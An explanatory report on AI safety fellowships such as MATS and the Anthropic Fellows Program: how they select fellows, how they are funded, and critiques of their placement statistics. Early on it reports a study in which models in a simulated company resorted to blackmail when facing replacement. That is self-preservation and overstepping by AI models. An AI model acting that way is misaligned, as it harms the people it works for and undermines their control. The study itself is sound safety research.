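# Alignment training programs and lab fellowships as routes to jobs on AI safety teams

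## What these programs are and how they lead to a lab job

AI safety fellowships are paid research placements. A newcomer to the field, the fellow, spends a few months on one project under an established researcher, the mentor, with no promise of a job afterward. Since 2021, a growing share of safety hires at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have come through these fellowships. The main frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A nonprofit runs the best-known program, MATS, and Anthropic and OpenAI run their own.

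A safety team is a group inside a frontier lab whose stated job is to make the lab's models safe. Anthropic's *Research* page lists an alignment team, which studies the risks of AI models and looks for ways to keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless; an interpretability team, which studies how language models work internally; and a red team, which stress-tests models. Anthropic reports that in one project from its fellowship, fellows put 16 models from several labs into a simulated company where the models could send emails and read sensitive files. When faced with replacement or a conflict of goals, models from across the labs did harmful things, including blackmail. Frontier labs also do capabilities work, which is mainly meant to make models more powerful and requires many of the same skills as safety work.

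No standard degree leads to a job on a safety team. Many senior machine learning researchers started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it opened a program for people from such fields. Before MATS existed, people who wanted to work on safety often had to arrange their own training. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a grantmaker who funds this kind of training, includes an account by Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, of how he did this after graduating in 2020. He nearly took a job at a trading firm, but instead spent a year on three consecutive internships, two at academic institutes and one at DeepMind. He thinks the research he did that year was poor, but by the end he knew people in the field and believed he could get a job in it. Anthropic then offered him one.

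The fellowships provide a supervisor and an income for long enough to finish a piece of research, which is roughly what Nanda had to find for himself. When Anthropic announced its own fellowship, it wrote that many capable engineers and researchers wanted to move into safety but did not know how. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year and concluded that supporting newcomers sped up its own safety research.

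### From a first course to a job offer

People usually first learn about AI safety in a reading course or student group. AGI Safety Fundamentals, which began in Cambridge, was an early course, and BlueDot Impact now offers similar ones online. Some people then work on their technical skills, for instance at ARENA, a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London for engineers moving into alignment. Others try a first project through SPAR, a remote mentoring program. *Math for AI safety* (2026) recommends both SPAR and MATS to mathematicians.

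The next step is to apply to a full-time program. For its summer 2026 cohort (the group that goes through a program in the same round), MATS (2026) asked applicants to fill out a form that takes an hour or two. Those who passed that stage went through some mix of reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews, depending on the mentors they had applied to. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that selective full-time programs accept 3 to 10 percent of applicants, part-time remote programs closer to 20 percent, and the Anthropic Fellows Program about 1.6 percent, on more than 2,000 applications. Because so few applicants get in, an employer can learn a good deal about a candidate from admission alone.

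MATS fellows then typically settle their project's research question with their mentor in the first weeks, write a research plan, and present a poster at a symposium after about three months. About three quarters of them stay for a funded research extension of 6 to 12 months. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose from these and shape them. Fellows in both programs are expected to produce something public, preferably a paper.

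By this time the mentor has watched the fellow work for months and can write a detailed reference. A mentor who works at a lab can also recommend the fellow directly to colleagues who are hiring. Two alumni on MATS's homepage, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, went on to jobs at Anthropic, one quickly and one more slowly. Nina Panickssery joined the summer 2023 cohort under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, published a paper on steering a language model's behavior that later won a conference award, and went to Anthropic as a research scientist. Johannes Treutlein had worked under Hubinger a year earlier, when Hubinger was still at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Treutlein says MATS "worked as a matchmaker" between them. He went on to a PhD program and joined Anthropic only in 2024.

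MATS picked those two for its own homepage, so they illustrate how the route works but are little evidence of how often it does. Plenty of people also skip or swap steps. Gabriel Wu, who works on alignment at OpenAI, does not mention MATS in his account of his path. He started in a weekly discussion group in a Harvard dining hall, then did an interpretability bootcamp and worked with two safety nonprofits.

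### Who runs the programs, and who employs the participants

MATS is an independent program. The nonprofit MATS Research houses the fellows and pays them a stipend. Mentors keep their jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and small research nonprofits. A fellow with an Anthropic mentor is therefore not on Anthropic's payroll.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is a lab-run fellowship in which Anthropic chooses and funds the fellows and its researchers mentor them, but the fellows are not Anthropic employees. According to a job posting from early 2026, they work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. The similar OpenAI Safety Fellowship offers a stipend, computing support and a desk at Constellation, a Berkeley research center that hosts many safety researchers, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems (OpenAI, 2026).

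A residency at OpenAI is a temporary job. OpenAI launched its Residency as "a pathway to a full-time role" and employed residents on salary for six months to work with its teams on active projects. A resident who stays on moves from one contract to another inside the same company, which is a much smaller step than a MATS fellow has to take. The Residency was never specifically about safety. It had one track for software engineers and another for scientists from outside machine learning, and the former trainees OpenAI quoted at the launch worked on commercial products and multimodal models as well as alignment.

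| Program | Run by | Mentors | Participant's status | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Nonprofit | Researchers at labs, nonprofits and government institutes | Fellow, not lab staff | 10–12 weeks, often followed by a 6–12 month extension |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | Anthropic researchers | Fellow, not lab staff | 4 months (6 at first) |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | OpenAI | OpenAI staff | Fellow, not lab staff | About 5 months |
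| OpenAI Residency (terms at launch) | OpenAI | OpenAI teams | Salaried employee | 6 months |

The word "residency" no longer reliably indicates who employs someone. In August 2026, MATS (2026) opened its own residency, which gives experienced researchers 6 to 24 months to pursue an ambitious agenda. The nonprofit pays their salaries itself.

### How the programs developed

OpenAI ran the first of these programs, though it didn't design them particularly for safety. In March 2018 it announced the Scholars program, which gave six to ten people from underrepresented groups $7,500 a month for three months to study deep learning and publish a project (OpenAI, 2018). OpenAI already had a separate Fellows program for people who had some machine learning experience and could commit for longer. The Residency succeeded both programs, with its first cohort due to start in April 2022. It replaced the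 curriculum with work on live projects.

MATS began in late 2021, when some full-time Stanford students ran a six-week trial through the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival. Hubinger was the only mentor. The organizers asked discussion leaders from the Cambridge AGI Safety Fundamentals course to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid those they chose for ten hours a week. The recruits worked through Hubinger's reading list, and each wrote an explanation and extension of an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger used these write-ups to decide who would go on to a two-month research program. SERI described the aim as helping people move from finishing a reading group to working on the problems as a job.

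MATS grew quickly. SERI listed 17 mentors for the winter of 2022. MATS counted 63 participants in its fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, and more than 527 people had gone through the program by August 2026. In 2026 it also moved to three cohorts a year (MATS, 2026).

MATS has changed its name, which can confuse readers of older documents. It first stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML is machine learning and "alignment theory" meant reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. People called it SERI MATS, after its host. The name later became "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", which suited a program that by then also covered interpretability and governance. The program now calls its participants "fellows" instead of "scholars". Until 2024 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) was MATS's fiscal sponsor and received grants on its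 behalf. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page records that MATS Research has been an independent charity since then.

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 (Built In, *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*) as a pilot for 10 to 15 people starting in March 2025. More than 200 people had taken part by autumn 2026. By then the program had also expanded beyond safety research to include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026. That autumn, Anthropic added a Residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, which lasts six weeks to six months and is paid at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000.

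### Effective altruism and the funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and time. Some give to global health charities, while others see the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI as the most pressing problem. EA's student groups at many universities, its careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, and its regular conferences have all steered people toward AI safety. A grantmaker suggests in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that EA was a far more common way in before 2023, and that newcomers now more often come to the field directly.

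She works at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025 and has funded MATS from the beginning. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 in early grants for the two-month program. It recommended $1,008,127 for the second cohort, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and a later pair of grants totaled $3,382,029, according to *MATS Research MATS Program 6.0 7.0*. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, calls it "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

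The Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its other grantees include BlueDot Impact, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and several university groups. A student might therefore join a club, take a course and then enter a fellowship, each partly funded by the same team. Other grantmakers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, also support AI safety work, and the labs fund their own programs.

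### Placement rates and conversion rates

Programs report their results as placement rates or conversion rates, which are easy to confuse. A placement rate is the share of a program's alumni who hold a given kind of job on a given date. A conversion rate is the share of a lab's fellows or residents whom the lab then hires.

Suppose a lab takes 20 fellows. A year after they finish, 8 work on the lab's safety teams, 2 do capabilities work at the same lab, 6 do safety research at other organizations, and 4 have left the field. The lab has hired 10 of its 20 fellows, a conversion rate of 50 percent. If only safety jobs count, the conversion rate is 40 percent. The placement rate in AI safety work at any organization is 70 percent, or 14 of the 20.

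A program could accurately advertise any of the three figures. MATS says about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety, which is a placement rate. Anthropic says more than 35 percent of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety, which is a conversion rate. The gap between the two numbers isn't evidence that MATS does better, because the first counts jobs anywhere in AI safety and the second counts only safety jobs at Anthropic.

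Neither rate measures what a program changed, because that depends on what would have happened to the same people without it. If 6 of the 8 fellows on the invented lab's safety teams would have been hired there anyway, the fellowship added two people, but the lab could still report a conversion rate of 50 percent.

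## How MATS chooses and trains its fellows

MATS planned its summer 2026 program as its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to its *Summer 2026* page. The program lasted 12 weeks, and fellows worked from Berkeley, London or, if their mentor agreed, remotely. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget. It also offered housing, meals, travel and help from a research manager, who keeps projects moving.

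MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now give the stipend for winter 2027 as $1,600 a week, up from $1,250 in the summer. MATS also offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. It has changed its full name again, to "Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security".

### Twelve weeks of supervised research

Fellows train mainly by doing a research project. They can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, with messages in between. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with research plans and stalled projects. MATS says some research managers also coach fellows on productivity, careers and conference submissions. The program includes workshops and seminars, but MATS discourages people who mainly want coursework or a credential from applying. Fellows share an office, meals and housing, so they learn a lot about each other's projects.

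A fellow's say over the project depends on the stream, which is one mentor or group of mentors with the fellows they choose. In a summer stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors set the direction and left the tactics to the fellows. In a stream on agent foundations, the theory of when people can justifiably trust AI systems, fellows could settle on a topic with the mentor by the second week. That mentor planned a one-hour one-on-one meeting with each fellow every week, plus a two-hour group meeting.

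The "megastream", a large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, matched fellows with projects more like a market. Anthropic ran a session at the start where dozens of researchers pitched projects. Fellows had about a week to try some before submitting their preferences. Whoever pitched a project normally became its primary mentor.

Fellows who want to stay for the extension need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess their work from the main program without knowing whose it is. About 80 percent of applicants get in. Since about three quarters of all fellows stay on, more than nine in ten probably apply. MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and another $8,000 for computing, according to its *Summer 2022* page. The extension accounts for about 60 percent of fellows' total time in MATS, so calling MATS a 12-week program understates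 how long a typical fellow does supervised research before looking for a job.

### Where the selection figures come from

*MATS fellow selection*, an unsigned analysis dated May 10, 2026, is the most detailed public account of how MATS picks fellows. It covers applications to five cohorts, from 6.0 to 10.0 (summer 2026), and compares them with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows.

The analysis probably came from someone at MATS or working closely with it. The author had applicants' test scores and mentors' ratings, and attributes one data preparation step to "Sanyu". MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page lists a program manager of that name who runs the application process. The notes on method also mention a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI agent may have done much of the work. Some of the written conclusions conflict with the tables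 beside them, and in those cases the tables are more reliable.

MATS confirms the outline of this process on its website. For winter 2027, it lists a general application, central evaluations, a review in which mentors rank applicants, and a final matching step. The scoring formula and the claim that a language model grades applications do not appear on that page, so both rest on the unsigned analysis.

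### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Before summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central review added in cohort 9.0. For cohort 10.0, MATS centralized the early stages. The acceptance numbers below come from *Stream–applicant matching*, and the other numbers come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of the 31 parts of the analysis.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
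|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted the offer | 108 | 4.9% |

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research areas, called tracks. Three quarters of them chose the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI models. A large language model (LLM) then screened out about one in ten applicants, those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. MATS bans LLM-written applications and may disqualify people who submit them.

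The second stage cut far more people. An LLM graded each applicant's materials against a rubric, and for the empirical track MATS combined the grades into a composite score. The analysis counts 804 applicants who went on to the mentors, though it repeatedly describes them as "the top ~600". The smaller figure may refer to the empirical track alone, since 638 of the 804 had chosen it. The matching page gives a third figure, 1,059, apparently because it counts people differently.

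Mentors made the final choice. They read the applications to their streams, often set work tests or held interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. Only about a quarter of the applicants who reached this stage were ranked by any mentor. MATS then matched the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own preferences and sent each successful applicant a single offer. Of the 108 who accepted, 40 got their first-choice stream and 66 got one of their top three.

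According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, interpretability mentors favored mathematics and relevant research experience, while mentors working on AI control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Because mentors' preferences differ by stream, a single composite score has to be a compromise between them.

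### How the composite score works

The LLM graded empirical applicants on research skills, machine learning engineering, software engineering, mathematics and soft skills. MATS first combined the three technical grades:

technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software + 0.20 × mathematics

It then calculated the composite, which runs from 0 to 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

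MATS multiplied each applicant's research skills score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. It then entered the adjusted score into the formula.

A hypothetical applicant scores 3 out of 4 for research skills, 2 for machine learning, 3 for software, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. The applicant's technical execution score is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7. If the research experience is directly relevant, the composite score is 0.50 × 3 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3, or about 2.90.

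If the same research counts as adjacent, perhaps because it was in computational physics, the research grade falls from 3 to 2.55 and the composite falls to 2.67. An extra point in machine learning would add only 0.175, too little to make up the loss. If the research counts as distant, the composite falls to about 2.30. Empirical applicants who reached the mentors averaged 2.46, so relevance alone can move this person from comfortably above that average to below it.

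MATS chose the weights by judgment. *Are the composite weights right?* estimates which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices, using data on 480 applicants, 65 of whom mentors ranked. Research skills received 0.57 of the total weight, close to the actual 0.50. Mathematics rose from 0.07 to 0.23, and machine learning fell from 0.175 to zero. The three technical grades overlap, and with so few ranked applicants a model can't easily separate their effects, so the zero doesn't mean mentors dislike machine learning skills. The new weights improved prediction by less than the margin of error.

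### Ways around the score

Some applicants reached the mentors despite a low composite score. According to *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, MATS advanced 14 because they scored in the top tenth on a coding test, and mentors ranked five of them. Another 133 advanced because the LLM recommended them for particular streams. Mentors ranked 22 of these, or 17 percent, close to the 19 percent for all empirical applicants who reached this stage.

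Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind runs his own selection process alongside the main one. Applications for his summer 2026 stream closed on December 23, almost four weeks before the general deadline. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) described a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 candidates, about eight of whom would go on to the 12-week program. This let Nanda watch candidates do research before committing to them, while most mentors had to decide from applications, interviews and short tests.

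The exploration phase also helps some participants who don't get a place with Neel Nanda. In cohort 8.0, five of them found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers from their projects, according to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open*. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, said he would interview candidates Nanda couldn't take in summer 2026.

Twenty-three of Nanda's trainees also appear in the general applicant data for that summer. The central process rejected 14 of them at the second stage, yet eight of those 14 ended up on a ranked list. The analyst concludes that the composite "correctly identified" the 14 as below the bar, but this is circular because the composite defines the bar. The ranked lists may include Nanda's own, so the eight rankings are not independent evidence that the score was wrong. They do show that a mentor who had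 seen people work could want them despite their low composite scores.

### What predicted admission

The analyst used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well each score predicted the mentors' choices. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant ranked by a stream has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant ranked by none. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1.0.

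*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite across all 1,683 empirical applicants. Streams ranked 29 percent of the top fifth by composite and under 1 percent of the bottom fifth. These figures overstate how well the composite predicts rankings, because MATS used it to decide whom the mentors would see, and most low scorers therefore could not be ranked. Among the 791 empirical applicants who applied to streams, the AUC was 0.68, meaning the composite scored a ranked applicant above an unranked one about two times in three.

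The analyst recommends automatically rejecting roughly the bottom third of this last group, saying that mentors "essentially never" rank such people. The table in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* contradicts this. Streams ranked 19 percent of applicants in the lowest tenth, 7 percent in the second-lowest and 30 percent in the third-lowest. A cutoff at the 30th percentile would have excluded about 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in that sample. Some of them had probably come in by the special routes, but a strict cutoff would have closed those routes too.

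Other tests added little to the composite. The most useful was a test of research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Its first part raised the AUC by about 0.05 in *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but that increase could have been chance. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, some applicants got high scores by cheating with AI, but mentors rarely ranked them.

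In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, references from people at AI safety organizations showed the largest gap of any kind. Streams ranked 19.6 percent of applicants who had one and 7.2 percent of those who didn't. The gap was much smaller for references from academics in AI or machine learning, at 11.3 percent against 7.1. MATS says applicants need no previous experience in AI safety, which may be true as a rule, but someone who has already worked with people in the field starts with better odds. Part of the gap reflects what else those applicants had done, and the effect of a reference can't be separated from the effect of the work that earned it.

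### What predicted good work in the program

How fellows perform once they arrive is a better test of a selection process than which applicants mentors choose, because mentors may choose on the wrong criteria. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The analyst had these ratings for cohorts up to 9.0, but not yet for summer 2026.

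CodeSignal, a standardized coding test, predicted who was admitted to MATS much better than it predicted mentors' ratings of those admitted. Its AUCs for admission to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, according to *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*. Among the people admitted, its correlations with mentors' ratings were roughly zero, at −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. Reviewers could see the scores in those cohorts, so the test may have predicted admission partly because they relied on it.

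The analyst takes this as a reason to drop the test. It is a fair argument against using small differences in coding scores to choose between good candidates, but it isn't evidence that coding ability doesn't matter. If MATS mostly admits strong coders, fellows won't differ much in coding, so their scores will explain little of the difference in how well they do. The weak coders who get in probably have another strength that made up for it. To find out how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some people regardless of their scores.

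MATS still tests technical skills. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account of the autumn 2026 round, describes an "applied AI assessment" and a research taste test, each lasting about an hour and a half. For winter 2027, MATS tells empirical applicants to allow three to five hours for a coding assessment.

The application as a whole predicted mentors' ratings of fellows somewhat better than the coding test alone. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined test scores, education and, where available, reviewers' scores. Together these explained 8 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 7.0, 34 percent in 8.0 and 26 percent in 9.0. Perfect prediction would be 100 percent. The analysis summarizes the three results as "at most ~25%", which is wrong for cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. The three figures average about 23 percent.

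The three figures are also not very precise. Each comes from between 55 and 67 fellows, and a model with several inputs can fit such a small group partly by luck. On the other hand, everyone in the data had already got through selection, which makes applications look less informative than they would be across all applicants. The low figure for 7.0 may reflect the lack of central reviewers' scores that year. Even so, the analyst reasonably concludes that applications can help identify people who are unlikely to do well, but that ranking the strongest candidates against each other "is largely guesswork".

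According to *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, fellows who got a high mark for one quality tended to get high marks for all of them, and a single "overall quality" factor accounted for at least 60 percent of the variation. Mentors may have formed a general impression of each fellow and marked every quality accordingly, which would make the separate ratings less informative.

References looked less useful by this measure. In cohort 9.0, fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65 out of 10, against 7.31 for the rest, according to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. The type of referee added no predictive value once the analyst accounted for central reviewers' scores. Publication record was a better predictor, and *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* calls it the most consistent signal for both mentors' ratings and later publications.

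Changes in how MATS selects people have had no obvious effect on the ratings so far. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, according to *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, even though MATS added central review in 9.0. The newer LLM grading may predict ratings less well than central review does. For *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, the analyst had an LLM sort the items on earlier applicants' résumés into tiers and counted the items in each. The counts explained about 5 percent of the variance in mentors' ratings in cohort 8.0 and 6 percent in 9.0, while the central review scores explained 16 and 18 percent. However, the counts were a crude stand-in for the full 2026 rubric, so a fair comparison would need that rubric applied to the same résumés, or mentors' ratings of the summer 2026 fellows.

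## Where MATS alumni went to work

MATS has published several figures on its alumni's careers, and the ones it advertises show about four in five alumni working in AI safety. None of the figures shows how many work at each frontier lab. They cover different groups of alumni at different dates and use different definitions of a safety job, so comparing them doesn't reveal a trend.

### The 2024 alumni survey

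In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Of about 157 alumni, 72 (46 percent) replied. About 35 of them (49 percent) said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control. Another 21 (29 percent) were doing alignment research independently, and one (1.4 percent) was working or interning on AI capabilities. The remaining 15 or so were doing something else.

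MATS combines the first two groups to get 78 percent, but their situations differ a lot. The first group includes everything from an internship at a small nonprofit to a permanent job at a frontier lab. When a reader asked MATS to list the lab jobs separately, it replied that alumni on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen the alignment category too, and that it was researching where each alumnus worked and would share the results. The second group, independent researchers, have no employer and often live on short-term grants. One respondent, who had spent years applying for safety jobs, had tried living on such grants and found it too stressful.

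Respondents described many kinds of work outside the labs. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford and still working on research begun at MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis. A third was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Several had founded organizations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training. When MATS asked about career plans, many respondents were pursuing academia or considering government and policy work, though one was about to pause a PhD to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic.

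MATS also asked about job applications. Since finishing the program, 54 percent of respondents (about 39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave more details, 64 percent had accepted an offer. Even if all 39 gave details, only about 25 accepted offers, fewer than the 35 people who said they were working or interning on alignment. Some of the 35 had probably founded organizations or returned to universities instead of going through ordinary hiring.

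The survey's main weakness is that more than half of the alumni didn't answer it. The 56 respondents in alignment work make up 36 percent of all 157 alumni, so the true share was at least that high. If all 85 or so people who didn't reply were working on alignment, the share would have been 90 percent. If half of them were, it would have been about 63 percent. The same calculation gives a range of 22 to 76 percent for alumni with a job or internship in alignment, not counting independent researchers.

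The extremes are unlikely, but there is no reason to assume that alumni who didn't answer the survey had the same careers as those who did. Alumni who stay in the field have more reason to answer, since they stay in touch with MATS and have good news to report, so the true figure was more likely below 78 percent than above it.

### The corrected capabilities figure

MATS first reported that five survey respondents, or 7 percent, were in capabilities work. It later removed two of them as outside the survey's scope because they hadn't completed the program before winter 2023–24. Two of the other three had first filled in the survey in September 2024, too late to be included in the statistics. That left one person in 72, or 1.4 percent.

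Adding the two late respondents back gives 3 in 74, or 4.1 percent. MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out several other alumni who also replied in September or later. That objection is fair, but the 1.4 percent figure people tend to repeat leaves out two of the three eligible alumni whom MATS knew to have chosen the capabilities category.

MATS published all three people's descriptions of their jobs. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and another worked on "alignment and pretraining" there. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from an enormous amount of text, and better pretraining generally makes models more powerful. The third person worked on safety-boosting startups at an incubator, which hardly fits the usual meaning of capabilities work. Only one of the three is counted in the 1.4 percent, so that figure leaves out at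 least one of the two people who worked on pretraining.

With numbers this small, one person's choice of category can double the result. Nonresponse could matter even more here than for the 78 percent, because alumni who took capabilities jobs may not want to tell the fellowship.

### The spring 2024 extension

MATS followed one group of fellows more closely and got less encouraging results. The group was the 36 people in the extension that ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, after the winter 2023–24 program. MATS surveyed 16 of them about their plans near the end of the extension. About five months after the extension ended, it surveyed and interviewed 18. The job data are from early December 2024.

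Eleven of the 18 (61 percent) were working full-time on AI safety, and four (22 percent) were doing some safety-related work. The other three (17 percent) had no job. MATS counted any paid position as employment, including one in academia or in another program.

Few of those working full-time on safety had a job at an established organization. Of the 18, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs, three were unemployed, one worked at a technical safety organization, and one was building skills in industry outside AI safety. MATS also mentions one fellow who co-founded a new organization, Decode Research, and one who joined a frontier lab. They are presumably among the remaining three.

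MATS writes that most of the fellows had aimed for a frontier lab, but it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did. Several had tried and failed, and at least one of them was now unemployed. One of the 18 fellows (about 6 percent) joined a lab, in a technical role outside safety, so the placement rate would be zero if it counted only safety jobs at labs.

It is less clear how many fellows most wanted to work at a lab. In the survey of 16, about 43 percent gave a job at an existing safety organization as their first choice, and about 56 percent gave it as their second. That category was broad enough to include capabilities roles and general engineering. So most fellows may have been open to working at a lab even if most didn't rank it first.

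The fellows didn't lack research to show an employer. About three-quarters of them had published their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or code. Their answers suggest other obstacles:

- At least 60 percent worried about their technical readiness, and some pointed to top labs asking for three to five years of software or machine learning engineering experience.
- Between 30 and 50 percent raised visa problems or the shortage of jobs outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Only about one in nine fellows spent the extension in Berkeley, while the rest were in London or working remotely.
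- Most were concerned about how few AI safety jobs there were and how many people wanted them.

MATS partly blamed the unemployment on its own process for helping fellows move on from the program. It concluded that some fellows had no backup plan, some struggled to move from supervised research to an industry role, and some lacked skills or research experience. It proposed identifying at-risk fellows earlier and offering career coaching throughout the extension.

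The share of the whole group in full-time safety work could be anywhere from 31 percent, if none of the other 18 fellows had such work, to 81 percent, if all of them did. The extension left out 27 of the 63 people in the winter cohort. Some of them may have skipped it because they already had a job, in which case the extension's results would understate the cohort's success.

As MATS acknowledges, five months is also a short time to judge a research career. Johannes Treutlein took about two years to get from MATS to Anthropic. Some of the 36 may well have reached a lab since. The follow-up is still valuable because MATS compared what people wanted with what they got, and its broader placement figures lack that comparison. In 2024, finishing both MATS and an extension did not guarantee a lab job.

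### The 80 percent claim

In its advertising for the winter 2026 program, MATS said that 80 percent of the alumni who graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security, including more than 200 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research "and more". The list combines three frontier labs with a government body, a policy research institute (RAND) and several independent research organizations, so lab employees could be a large majority of the 200 or a small minority. Some of the 200 may also work at organizations that MATS didn't name.

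MATS had good reason to leave out people who had just finished. At the time of that announcement, 75 of the 98 fellows in its latest cohort were continuing into the extension, so most weren't looking for permanent jobs yet. But MATS hasn't always stated the cutoff. When advertising its summer 2026 program, MATS wrote that about 80 percent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and put that figure next to a total of 446 fellows, so a reader would naturally take it as 80 percent of the 446. Ryan Kidd again specified pre-2025 alumni in a fundraising statement, and MATS did the same when recruiting for autumn 2026.

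These repeated statements describe the same group of people, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The figure may have stayed at 80 percent because careers were stable or because MATS didn't recalculate it. MATS also claims that about 10 percent of alumni have co-founded a safety or security startup. Founders of safety organizations are presumably part of the 80 percent, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

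The figure is slightly higher than the 78 percent from 2024, but the two may not be comparable. The earlier figure covered only people who answered a survey, while the later one refers to all pre-2025 alumni. MATS gives no method alongside the claim, but if it looked up each person, as it said in 2024 that it was doing, the later figure would be the better measurement. MATS also doesn't say whether it counts independent research as working in AI safety. Leaving out independent researchers would have cut the share in the 2024 survey from 78 percent to 49.

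*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an outside count by Christopher Clay, draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Clay estimated that about 80 percent of alumni across the nine programs were still working in AI safety, and noted that this was in line with MATS's own figure.

This is some support for MATS, since Clay used public profiles rather than a survey. However, Clay made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and then judging by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The sample also included only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left for unrelated careers have less reason to list it, so the sample probably leans toward those who stayed.

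Clay also found that 15 of the 218 MATS profiles, or 6.9 percent, showed another fellowship after MATS, compared with 11.1 percent across all nine programs. Another fellowship keeps a person in AI safety without giving them a permanent job, but so few MATS alumni did one that it can account for only a small part of the 80 percent.

### The 2025 survey and its "frontier lab" column

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, from roughly a quarter of the more than 450 fellows it had counted by then. The unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process breaks down 106 of the replies by the respondent's latest cohort, leaving out people from before cohort 4.0. It appears to contain the missing number, the share of alumni at frontier labs.

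| Latest cohort | Replies | "AI safety org" | "Frontier lab" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 5.0 | 6 | 83% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6.0 | 11 | 100% | 91% |
| 6.1 | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| 7.0 | 10 | 100% | 80% |
| 7.1 | 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 8.0 | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| 8.1 | 18 | 94% | 100% |

Weighting each row of the last column by its number of replies gives 86 of 106 people, or 81 percent. That figure is almost certainly not the share of MATS alumni who go to work for a frontier lab.

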